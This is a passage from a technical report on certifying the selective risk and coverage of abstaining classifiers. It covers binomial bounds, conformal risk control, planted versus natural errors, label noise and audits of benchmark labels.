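Choosing the threshold on the same cases used to measure its risk makes a lucky result more likely. If ten thresholds all have a true risk of 3%, and a developer measures each on its own 100 answers, the chance that at least one shows no errors is about 39%. In general, if each of N independent tests has a probability δ of passing a bad threshold, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021). Thresholds on a single curve share many of their answers, so the chance of a lucky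 one is lower than 39% but still higher than for a threshold fixed in advance. For this reason, *When should we trust the annotation?* advises against simply setting the threshold where the risk on held-out data matches the target.

### The binomial bound and the cases it needs

Suppose the threshold is fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels, and the classifier answers n of the calibration cases with k errors. The number of errors then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. An upper bound b on the true selective risk is the solution of:

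Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true risk is b. If the true risk were above b, that probability would be less than δ. Over repeated samples, the true risk exceeds the bound with probability at most δ. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe as the tightest possible for a single classifier tested on a labelled sample.

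With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. To certify a risk below 1% at 95% confidence, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the classifier must give 299 answers without an error. A 5% target requires 59. These counts include only answered cases, so a classifier that answers 20% of cases needs about 1,495 calibration cases to give 299 answers on average. About half of all calibration sets of that size would contain fewer than 299 answered cases. For a 95% chance of getting enough, about 1,630 calibration cases are needed.

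Testing several thresholds requires a correction. The simplest, Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of thresholds, so that the chance of passing any bad threshold is still at most δ. With ten thresholds, each test has a δ of 0.005 instead of 0.05, and the requirement for a 1% target rises from 299 answers to 528. The requirement less than doubles because it depends on the logarithm of δ. The table shows how many answers are needed if some are wrong.

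| Errors among the answers | Risk below 1%, one threshold | Risk below 1%, ten thresholds | Risk below 5%, one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 528 | 59 |
| 1 | 473 | 740 | 93 |
| 2 | 628 | 924 | 124 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,094 | 153 |

Even a classifier that meets the target may be unlikely to pass with the minimum sample size. If its true risk is 0.5%, half the target, it has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error. With a true risk of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A developer who expects a few errors should plan for a larger sample from the start. Adding cases after each failure until the test passes amounts to running several tests and requires a correction for repeated testing.

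Some papers use a simpler bound, Hoeffding's inequality. As stated in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, the chance that the measured risk at a fixed threshold is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). The formula is easy to use but doesn't account for how little an error rate near zero varies from sample to sample. A one-sided version needs 14,979 error-free answers to certify a risk below 1%, about fifty times as many as the binomial bound.

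### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv combined the binomial bound with a search for the threshold that gives the most coverage. Their procedure, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), starts from a trained classifier, a confidence score, m calibration cases, a target risk and a value of δ. It works as follows:

1. Sort the calibration cases by confidence. Each score is a candidate threshold.
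2. Take the candidate in the middle of the current range and count the answers and errors at that threshold.
3. Compute the binomial upper bound on the selective risk, using δ divided by the number of rounds, which is log₂ m rounded up.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. After the last round, return the final threshold and its bound.

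Because the search halves the range of candidate thresholds each round, it needs only 13 rounds for 5,000 calibration cases, which keeps the correction for multiple testing small. At 95% confidence overall, certifying a risk below 1% requires 554 error-free answers, compared with 1,146 when correcting for all 5,000 candidates.

The search has two weaknesses. First, selective risk can rise and fall along the curve, so the bound may cross the target more than once and the search may miss a threshold with higher coverage. Second, the published proof, which is only a sketch, treats each threshold as fixed in advance. The labels seen in one round determine the next threshold, so dividing δ by the number of rounds may be too small a correction. A developer can avoid the second problem by fixing a short list of thresholds on separate data and dividing δ by the length of the list.

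Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on three sets of photographs with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, they used about 5,000 photographs for calibration and another 5,000 for testing. With a target risk of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of the test cases with a selective risk of 0.92%. Their best-known reported result is a 2% error rate on ImageNet, guaranteed with 99.9% probability, at almost 60% coverage. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and an answer counted as right if the true class was among the network's five best guesses.

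The printed bounds appear too tight for 99.9% confidence. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the reported calibration figures correspond to 31 errors in 3,911 answers. With δ = 0.001, the binomial formula gives a bound of about 1.3% for one threshold and about 1.5% once δ is divided by 13, but the printed bound is 0.99%. For the ImageNet result, the same calculation gives about 2.3% instead of 2%. All 38 reported test risks were below their printed bounds, so the thresholds worked well on those data. But one split of each dataset cannot confirm a 99.9% guarantee, and the published coverages probably overstate what SGR can certify at that level.

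Geifman and El-Yaniv also tested six or seven target risks per table without correcting for the number of targets. They mention this and consider it minor because δ is so small. The missing correction matters more for someone who works at 95% confidence, tries many targets and keeps the most attractive result.

### Learn-then-test

*Learn then Test* (2021) tests, for each threshold, the hypothesis that its risk is above the target. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the risk were exactly at the target, and a threshold passes if its p-value is small enough. A correction for multiple testing keeps the chance of passing any threshold whose risk is above the target at or below δ. The user can then choose any threshold that passed, such as the one with the most coverage.

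The developer can use a Bonferroni correction, but *Learn then Test* reports that fixed-sequence testing often certifies many more thresholds. The developer orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, usually from strictest to most lenient, then tests each in turn at the full δ and stops at the first failure. δ need not be divided among the tests, because the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

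Suppose a developer has 1,500 calibration cases, a target risk of 1% and a confidence level of 95%. Four thresholds, fixed on other data, give 300, 450, 600 and 750 answers, with 0, 0, 1 and 3 errors. The first three pass because, according to the table, 299 answers are enough with no errors and 473 with one. The fourth fails because three errors require 773 answers. The developer can therefore use the third threshold, which has a coverage of about 40%. A Bonferroni correction for four thresholds would allow only the second, which has a coverage of about 30%.

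The order of the tests matters because the sequence ends at the first failure. If the one error had been among the 300 most confident answers, the first test would have failed and no threshold would have been certified, even though the third would still have had one error in 600 answers. *Learn then Test* therefore also allows several starting points, with δ divided among them.

### Guarantees that hold on average

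SGR and learn-then-test guarantee, with high probability, that the chosen threshold has a risk below the target. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a weaker guarantee that needs fewer cases. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on case i at threshold λ, between 0 and 1, and suppose that raising the threshold never increases it. The method chooses the lowest threshold for which:

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

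The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next case. Because that case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its expected loss is at most α. For generalised risk, the loss is 1 when the system gives a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 2%, the system may make up to 19 errors. A target of 1% can be met with as few as 99 cases if the system makes no errors. These counts include every case received, whether or not the system answers it.

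The expected loss is an average over the next case and all the calibration sets that someone might have drawn. Suppose half of all calibration sets lead to a threshold with a true risk of 1% and the other half to one with 3%. The average is 2%, so a target of 2% holds, but any one hospital has an even chance of deploying a system with a risk of 3%. A high-probability guarantee at 95% would exclude this situation, but it would still allow 5% of calibration sets to lead to a risk above the target, by any amount.

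*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026), a preprint, applies conformal risk control to language models that assign network intrusion alerts to types of attack, using 200 alerts for calibration. In 65 of the 72 combinations of model, dataset and target, the measured risk stayed at or below the target in all five random splits of the data. In the other seven, it exceeded the target at least once. This is consistent with the guarantee, which holds on average and allows individual splits to exceed the target. Someone who will calibrate once and then deploy the system for years may therefore prefer a high-probability guarantee.

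### Why selective risk is harder to control

Generalised risk suits conformal risk control because it never increases as the threshold rises, whereas selective risk can, as in the ten-case example. But when coverage is low, a guarantee on generalised risk allows a much higher selective risk. If the generalised risk is 2% and the system answers 20% of cases, the selective risk is 10%. A selective risk of 1% at this coverage requires a generalised risk of 0.2%, and to guarantee that, conformal risk control needs at least 499 calibration cases, even with no errors among them.

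*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) controls selective risk directly by using a different loss: 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and α for an abstention. The average loss over all cases is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. But lowering the threshold past a case now changes its loss from α to either 0 or 1, so the loss can go up or down and the original proof no longer applies.

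*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses an example in which the method then fails badly. Every threshold except the last has an unacceptable true risk p, and the thresholds' measured risks are independent of each other. The method tries the thresholds in order and stops at the first one that looks acceptable. If there are m bad thresholds and each has probability q of looking acceptable, the expected loss is p(1 − (1 − q)ᵐ). With 100 calibration cases, a target of 10% and p = 20%, q is about 0.0023. Ten bad thresholds then give an expected loss of about 0.5%, but 1,000 give 18%. The example is contrived, since neighbouring thresholds on a real curve have similar measured risks, but it shows why a finer grid of thresholds can need more data.

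For losses between 0 and 1, Aldirawi and colleagues prove that with m thresholds and n calibration cases, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most an amount of order √(log m / n), provided the cases are independent and the last threshold is safe. With 100 thresholds, this bound is 0.056 for 1,000 calibration cases, 0.018 for 10,000 and 0.0056 for 100,000. A developer can subtract the bound from the target in advance, but not for a 1% target with 10,000 cases, because the bound is then larger than the target.

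Angelopoulos instead bases the correction on how much the choice of threshold depends on any single case. Removing one case hardly changes the threshold if the error rate along the ranking crosses the target once and keeps moving away, but it can change the threshold a lot if the error rate hovers near the target. For an ImageNet classifier, Angelopoulos estimated a correction of only 0.006 by repeatedly resampling 1,000 calibration cases. Over 100 trials with a target accuracy of 90%, accuracy averaged just below the target without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. Learn-then-test, set to 90% confidence, was much more conservative and its results varied more.

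There is still no proof that the resampled estimate is large enough, so the corrected method is not fully guaranteed. The correction applies to the average loss over all cases, so it must be divided by coverage to give its effect on selective risk. At 20% coverage, an excess of 0.006 in the average loss could mean an excess of 0.03 in selective risk. The corollary on selective accuracy omits this division, apparently by mistake.

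Another approach is to select the cases to answer first, then apply conformal risk control only to those. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) points out that selection can destroy exchangeability. A threshold that depends on the calibration cases but not on the new one treats the new case differently from the others. The selected cases remain exchangeable if the selection rule is symmetric, meaning that reordering all the cases, including the new one, never changes which ones it selects. One such rule selects the most confident fifth of all these cases.

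### The coverage floor

A system that never answers has a generalised risk of zero and meets any cap. Li encountered this with a conventional machine-learning model that met its risk target in one training run without handling any alerts. The result did not recur in 20 retrainings, but it would have met the cap each time. A system that does answer can also meet a cap of α with every answer wrong, as long as its coverage is no higher than α.

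A cap on selective risk excludes that last possibility, since most answers must be right, but a system could still meet it by answering only a few easy cases. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) describes a less extreme case, a system that checks whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. To keep its guarantee on selective risk, the system had to abstain on 51% of cases, which left its coverage well below the target set in advance. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it holds in the limit of a very large sample but gives no firm bound for a sample of a given size.

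The remedy is to require a minimum coverage as well as a maximum generalised risk. If the generalised risk is at most α and coverage is at least ρ, then the selective risk is at most α/ρ, and the system answers at least a share ρ − α of all cases correctly. In Li's example, with a 5% cap on generalised risk and an 80% coverage floor, the selective risk is at most 6.25% and at least 75% of cases get a correct answer.

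Coverage is easier to certify than risk because it requires no labels. One runs the system on a sample of new cases and counts its answers. If it answers 85% of 1,000 cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 81% on its true coverage, at 95% confidence. Li combines a bound of this kind with conformal risk control, but does not claim a single confidence level for the two guarantees together, because the risk guarantee holds only on average.

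For some classifiers, no threshold can meet both the coverage floor and the risk cap. Li checked whether any threshold could reach 50% coverage within the risk cap for the three combinations of model and dataset that gave the fewest correct automatic answers. A different threshold could do so for one combination, but no threshold could for the other two, so recalibration would not have helped them.

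### Guaranteeing risk and coverage together

Guaranteeing both risk and coverage at one fixed threshold requires two binomial bounds, an upper bound on selective risk and a lower bound on coverage. Suppose a system answers 500 of 2,000 calibration cases and makes no errors. If each bound is allowed a 2.5% chance of failure, selective risk is at most 0.74% and coverage is at least 23%, with 95% confidence in both together. If the guarantee must hold for several thresholds, the 5% total chance of failure has to be divided among all their bounds. The supported frontier is the set of the best pairs of coverage and risk for which the data justify such bounds in a stated population.

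Published methods have usually guaranteed only the risk. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that the sources it reviewed either maximise coverage or only report it, and proposes a joint requirement on risk and coverage. A preprint from earlier that year, Yu and Liu's *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), already guarantees both, with an upper bound on selective risk and a lower bound on coverage that hold jointly after a search over a fixed list of settings. It also gives a lower bound on the system's usefulness, defined as the value of its answers minus a penalty for its abstentions. The method handles losses other than right-or-wrong scoring, such as the share of an image's pixels that a system mislabels.

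Yu and Liu use three separate sets of independent cases. They train the classifier and its confidence score on the first, fix the list of settings and the targets on the second, and certify the result on the third. For each setting, the method checks whether the upper bound on risk is below the cap and the lower bound on coverage is above the floor. It returns the most useful setting that passes both checks, or reports that none does. The theoretical guarantee requires at least 32 ln(32m/δ)/π certification cases, where m is the number of settings, 1 − δ the confidence level and π the coverage floor. For ten settings, 95% confidence and a floor of 20%, this is 1,403 cases.

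Meeting this minimum does not guarantee that any setting will pass. With a 1% cap, 20% coverage and no errors, Yu and Liu's risk bound needs about 12,000 cases for ten settings. The binomial bound with a Bonferroni correction needs 528 answers, or about 2,640 cases. Part of the difference arises because Yu and Liu's confidence level also applies to coverage and usefulness, but most of it comes from using a bound designed for general losses. For right-or-wrong scoring, a pair of binomial bounds is simpler and usually needs far less data.

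Their experiments, too, suggest that the best method depends on the loss. On a task of dividing photographs into labelled regions, scored by pixel accuracy, the method certified coverage 22 percentage points higher than one based on Hoeffding's inequality. On a second image dataset, where each result counted as a success or a failure, the Hoeffding method did better.

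## Natural errors and the labels that reveal them

The bounds in the previous section use the number of errors as given. That number can mislead if researchers created the errors artificially or if some of the reference labels (the answers counted as correct) are wrong.

### Natural, planted and provoked errors

A natural error is a mistake that a classifier makes unprompted on cases as they arise. Researchers also produce errors on purpose:

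- for a planted fault, someone turns a right answer into a wrong one, for instance by changing a date in a true sentence;
- for a synthetic corruption, someone alters the input, for instance by adding noise to a photograph, and the classifier then makes its own mistake;
- for an adversarially chosen case, someone searches for inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

In *Mycelium*, a preprint on detecting hallucinations (fluent statements that the evidence does not support), Belikova and Rykov (2026) add a "semi-natural" kind of error. These are genuine errors that a language model makes under conditions arranged to provoke them, such as withholding a passage it needs to answer a question. Belikova and Rykov warn that such test sets contain too many of the failures that the conditions provoke.

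The difference between planted and natural errors matters when a hallucination detector supplies the confidence score for a language model's answers. If the test answers contain planted errors, the risk–coverage curve measures how well the detector ranks those errors below right answers. It may rank the model's own errors differently. The model generated the words in a natural error, so it often gave them a high probability. Someone who plants an error by swapping a word may insert one to which the model gives a low probability, and a score based on the model's probabilities will then catch it easily.

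The number of planted errors is also arbitrary. Suppose a detector accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If half the test answers are wrong, coverage is 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 and selective risk is 0.10/0.55, or 18%. If only 5% of the model's answers are wrong in normal use, the same detector has a coverage of 0.865 and a selective risk of 1.2%. Anyone who knows the natural error rate can make this correction. But if natural errors are harder to spot and the detector accepts half of them, the risk in normal use is 2.8%, and reweighting the planted errors would still give 1.2%.

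The main argument for planting errors is that natural ones are hard to collect. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), a preprint that plants errors in text, points out that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to annotate, whereas whoever plants an error knows exactly where it is. *OptArgus* (2026), for example, builds its test set of natural errors from the mistakes language models make when turning written problems into mathematical optimisation models. It leaves out some of the strongest commercial language models because they would have made too few errors on the 484 problems for a large annotation study, so the errors it contains come from weaker models.

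### Tests on both kinds of error

The clearest comparison of planted and natural errors comes from newspaper corrections. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) collected 234 corrections published by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and classified the mistakes. They planted similar mistakes in other Nikkei articles by replacing names, numbers, dates and units, and asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, to mark the wrong words. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of marked words that were wrong with the share of wrong words that it marked. F1 was 52.0% on the planted errors but only 16.9% on 147 real ones. When the model was asked to mark whole sentences instead, F1 was 43.8% on planted errors and 10.6% on real ones.

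The gap is striking because Iwamoto and colleagues kept only real errors that someone could fix by replacing a word or number. Almost every article in both sets contained an error, so the share of faulty articles cannot explain the drop. Some planted errors were probably too easy, since mistakes in units or the number of digits often produce absurd values, such as a record human body weight of 635 grams. Synonym errors, such as "sales" for "operating profit", made up 18 of the real corrections, but the researchers planted none because the swap often left the text true. Even the labels of planted errors were not fully reliable, as 30 test cases turned out to contain no factual error.

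*HalluGen* (2025), a study of image restoration, found a smaller gap between planted and real errors. It trained a detector on 4,350 images, many with planted hallucinations. The detector's AUROC was 0.91 for planted details that contradicted the original measurement, 0.77 for planted details that were consistent with it, and 0.73 for the real output of restoration systems. An even mix of the two planted kinds would give about 0.84, so a summary score for planted errors depends heavily on the kinds of error chosen and their proportions. In text summarisation, *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) found that detectors trained on planted errors did very well on new planted errors, but that further improvement on planted errors did not necessarily carry over to the errors of real summarisers.

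*HalluPeer* (2026), a preprint on false statements in scientific peer reviews, provides the best evidence in favour of planted errors. A detector trained only on planted errors found all 20 genuine errors that annotators had identified in 1,161 real reviews, but wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound cases. With 20 errors to find, a detector that misses 14% of natural errors would still have about a 5% chance of finding them all. The result suggests that planted errors make good training material. It does not support using them to measure risk, because the detection rate and the false-flag rate were both measured on real reviews.

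Planted errors can also look realistic without being equivalent to natural ones. In *Wronging a Right* (2018), one person tried in three trials to pick out 50 computer-generated ungrammatical sentences mixed with 50 real ones, and found only 14% to 28% of them. An automatic score may still depend on cues that a person does not notice.

For image classifiers, the dispute is over whether robustness to synthetic corruptions predicts robustness to changes that arise naturally in photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that it did so weakly at most. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) argued that the choice of corruptions matters, and selected sets that predicted natural robustness better than the existing benchmarks. Robustness here means how well overall performance holds up,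 so even a good prediction of it would not show where the errors fall in the confidence ranking, which a risk–coverage curve requires.

Planted errors are useful for training a detector and for checking whether it can catch a rare kind of fault at all. But the selective risk reported for a population should be estimated from natural errors made by the classifier that will be used.

### How wrong labels distort low risks

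Natural errors have to be found by comparing answers with reference labels, and some of those labels will be wrong. Let r be the true selective risk and q the share of wrong labels among the answered cases. With two classes, an answer disagrees with its label when exactly one of them is wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent:

measured risk = r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q = r + q − 2rq

If 0.5% of answers and 2% of labels are wrong, the measured risk is 2.48%. Even a perfect classifier would have a measured risk of 2%. Collecting more cases with labels of the same quality does not help, because the measured risk converges to 2.48%. A run of 299 answers that all match their labels would certify a risk below 1%, but the chance of such a run is only about 0.05%, and the chance of a perfect match shrinks further as the sample grows.

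Label errors distort the curve most at its low-risk end. If the true risk at full coverage is 10%, the measured risk is 11.6%, and wrong labels cause about 16% of the apparent errors. At a stricter threshold with a true risk of 0.5%, they cause 80%. Because label errors remain as the threshold rises, a reader of the curve might conclude that raising it further achieves nothing, even though the classifier is still improving.

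In principle, we can subtract the label errors using r = (measured risk − q)/(1 − 2q), but we must know q very accurately. With a measured risk of 2.48%, the formula gives a true risk of 0.5% if q is 2%, 1.0% if q is 1.5%, and a negative number if q is 2.5%.

Label mistakes are also not always independent of the classifier's behavior. They may be concentrated among the difficult cases on which it abstains, so the labels of answered cases are cleaner than average. More dangerously, a classifier trained on labels from the same annotators may learn their mistakes. Suppose 2% of answered cases have wrong labels, and the classifier repeats all of them and errs on another 0.5% of answered cases. Its true risk is 2.5%, but its measured risk is only 0.5%.

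### Audits of benchmark labels

Wrong labels are common even in widely used benchmarks. Northcutt and colleagues showed in 2021 that these errors can lead people to choose the worse model, according to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025). Vendrow and colleagues audited samples from 15 benchmarks for language models. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels, removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and called the corrected versions "platinum" benchmarks.

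| Benchmark | Questions in sample | Removed or relabelled | Mean errors per model before | Mean errors per model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 90 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Winograd WSC (pronouns) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Faulty questions or labels caused more than half of the apparent errors in eight of the 14 benchmarks where the audit could make this comparison. (The paper's text puts the share of faulty GSM8K questions at 5%, but its table gives 27 of 300, or 9%.) The audit also found genuine errors that the bad labels had hidden. Almost every model still failed some simple questions after the corrections, although researchers had tended to treat the last few per cent of errors on such benchmarks as label noise.

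Harder tests can have far more faults, because checking a difficult answer takes more expertise. FrontierMath is a set of advanced mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, produced with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI reported in June in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that it had addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

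OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark in which a model changes a piece of software and automatic tests check whether the change works. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. The remaining 445 tasks did not get these deeper reviews, so both counts could be too low.

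Many of the faults caused tests to reject working solutions, but some let incomplete solutions pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little. Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the benchmark, but by the engineers' count only 65.9% of the tasks were not broken, so passes on broken tasks must account for at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be deserved, since a good solution can satisfy even an unreasonable test. Still, correcting only the wrongly rejected solutions would make the models look better than they are.

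### Why rechecking only disagreements lowers the measured risk

Rechecking only the cases where the answer and the label disagree saves expert time and removes false alarms, where the answer was right and the label wrong. But it never finds cases where both are wrong in the same way, so even with perfect experts the corrected risk is equal to or lower than the true risk.

The statistical guidance from the FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, includes an example in which a new test and an older, imperfect test give results for 220 patients and disagree on nine. A reliable reference test on those nine patients shows that the new test was right on eight and wrong on one. Applying the reference test to all 220 patients reveals seven more errors by the new test, all in patients on whom the new and old tests agreed.

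| Method | Apparent errors of the new test | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the older test | 9 | 4.1% |
| Recheck only the nine disagreements | 1 | 0.5% |
| Apply the reference test to everyone | 8 | 3.6% |

Here the partial recheck gives a worse estimate than no recheck. The FDA notes that even flipping a coin to settle the disagreements would increase the new test's apparent agreement, because cases can only move from disagreement to agreement. It recommends using a true reference standard and checking at least some of the cases where the two tests agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also reports that experts typically advise against rechecking only disagreements because doing so biases the estimates.

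Benchmark audits have the same weakness to varying degrees. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of the predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. That is good evidence of wrongful failures, but it does not show how many of the tasks that models usually passed had tests that accepted wrong solutions. The platinum benchmarks are less exposed, because Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question on which at least one model disagreed with the label. The method still misses questions where every model gave the same wrong answer as the label, so they call their count of faults a lower bound.

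### Sampling by confidence band

A better way to use limited expert time is to divide the cases into bands by confidence score and check a random sample from each. The share checked can differ between bands as long as it is known and never zero. Each checked case then counts for all the cases it represents, so if experts check one case in 25 in a band, each error they find there counts as 25.

Suppose a system has scored 100,000 cases and experts can check 3,000. They concentrate on the high-confidence cases, where errors are rarest and a claim of low risk needs the most evidence.

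| Confidence band | Cases | Checked | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60,000 | 2,400 | 25 | 8 | 200 |
| Middle | 30,000 | 500 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Low | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |

The raw error rate among the checked cases is 38/3,000, or 1.3%, but this rate does not describe any population of interest. The weighted figures give three points on the curve. Answering only the high band gives a coverage of 0.6 and an estimated selective risk of 0.33%. Adding the middle band raises coverage to 0.9 and estimated risk to 0.89%, and answering everything gives an estimated risk of 2.8%.

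Eight confident errors are too few to show what kinds of case cause them. If the cases already have cheap but imperfect labels, the experts can use these to find more errors. Suppose the system's answers in the high band disagree with the labels in 1,200 cases and agree in 58,800, and that 140 of the disagreements and 60 of the agreements are system errors. Checking half of the disagreements and one in 30 of the agreements takes 2,560 checks. On average, this finds 70 errors among the disagreements, each counted twice, and two among the agreements, each counted 30 times, for an estimated total of 140 + 60 = 200. If the experts had checked only disagreements, they would have estimated the risk at 0.23% instead of 0.33%.

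The method works only if the experts' labels are much better than the ones they are checking. It helps if the experts decide before seeing the system's answer or the old label. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers formed a view of each task before they saw the automatic analysis. The experts also need a way to record cases that no annotator could settle and answers that are only partly right, without having to mark them right or wrong.

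The weighted sample contains about 72 confident errors, compared with eight or nine expected in a simple random sample of 2,560 cases from the same band. It also reduces the standard error of the estimated risk by about a third, but it does not give a tighter guaranteed upper bound. One can calculate separate binomial bounds for the disagreements and agreements, each with a 2.5% chance of failure, and weight them by their shares of the band. With the expected numbers of errors, this gives an upper bound of about 0.65% on selective risk at 95% confidence. The simple random sample gives a slightly lower bound, about 0.6%, because agreements make up 98% of the band and the weighted design checks fewer of them.

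## Hard but supported inputs

A classifier may give a wrong answer because the case contains too little information to settle it, or despite evidence that a competent person would read correctly. A reliable label can show that the answer was wrong, but not whether the classifier could have got it right. Both count as errors in a risk–coverage curve, although they have different remedies.

### Two tests for a supported case

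A case is supported if it lies within the domain that the classifier's developers intended and its evidence is enough for a competent judge to determine the answer. The judge must use only the evidence that the classifier receives, so a later scan that reveals the diagnosis does not make the first scan sufficient. A supported case is hard if the classifier often errs on cases like it. A case that is hard for one classifier may be easy for a better one, but whether it is supported depends only on the evidence and the intended domain.

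Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, study a task that can supply an example. A network looks at a chest X-ray and decides whether the patient has a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat effusions with a chest tube, so the network can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. For a system meant for adults, three difficult films might be:

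- hard but supported: a radiologist can plainly see the fluid, but the patient has no tube and the network answers "no effusion";
- irreducible noise: a faint shadow could be a little fluid or an old scar, and patients with films like this turn out to have either;
- novel: the film shows a child's chest.

A radiologist may read the child's film easily, but the film still fails the domain test. No classifier that sees only the film can always be right about the faint shadow.

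Someone has to decide which cases the evidence settles. One annotator's hesitation is weak evidence of noise, because a more careful or expert reader might have no doubt. Agreement among several competent judges who answer independently is better evidence. In Geist and Wilkinson's digit test, even a single human reader did far better than the machines, so most of the machines' errors were probably on hard but supported digits.

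### Leaving these cases out, or adding too many

Suppose a test set has 900 routine films, on which the classifier makes 9 errors, and 100 novel films, on which any answer counts as wrong. The system ranks its confidence with a novelty detector, which measures how unlike the training data a case is, so the novel films come last. If the system refuses those 100 films, its coverage is 0.9 and its selective risk is 1%. The detector looks like a good abstention rule, but it could get this result without being able to separate right answers from wrong ones on familiar films.

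A second test set might replace 100 of the routine films with hard but supported ones. Suppose the classifier makes 40 errors on these and 8 on the remaining 800 routine films. If the hard films look ordinary, the novelty detector accepts them all, and the system makes 48 errors in 900 answers, a selective risk of 5.3%. With a score that also detects doubtful answers, the system might refuse the novel films and 80 of the hard ones, including 36 of the 40 that the classifier gets wrong. The system would then make 12 errors in 820 answers, a selective risk of 1.5%. The first test set could not have shown that this score was better.

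Too many hard cases distort the curve in the opposite direction. Call each named kind of case a stratum, and let stratum s have a share π of the population, a coverage c and a selective risk r at some threshold. Then:

coverage = Σ πₛcₛ

selective risk = Σ πₛcₛrₛ / Σ πₛcₛ

For example, a system might answer 95% of routine cases with a risk of 0.5% and 40% of hard but supported cases with a risk of 15%. The share of hard cases then determines the result:

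| Share of hard cases | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.895 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.675 | 4.8% |

If hard cases make up 10% of the real population, a test set without them understates the risk by more than half, and one made up half of hard cases overstates it about fourfold. Researchers can still oversample hard cases to measure their coverage and risk precisely, if they then weight the strata by their true shares. They must also define the stratum without looking at this classifier's mistakes. A collection of films that the classifier got wrong has an error rate of 100% by construction, so it can't be used to estimate how often the classifier errs on films of that kind.

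### Refusals of supported cases

Overall coverage does not show whether a classifier refused cases that nobody could settle or cases that a person could settle at a glance. Suppose 1,000 films consist of 800 routine, 100 hard but supported, and 100 noisy films. Two systems each make 8 errors on the routine films. System A refuses all the noisy films and makes 20 errors on the hard ones. System B refuses all the hard films and makes 20 errors on the noisy ones. Both have a coverage of 0.9 and a selective risk of 28/900, or 3.1%.

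A radiologist cannot decide the cases System A refuses from the film and has to order another test, but can decide all of the cases System B refuses from the film alone. B may therefore be more useful in a hospital with enough radiologists. If nobody reviews the refusals promptly, however, B leaves 100 patients without an answer that their films could have provided. B needs a better classifier or confidence score to answer its refused cases, whereas A can answer its own reliably only with more evidence.

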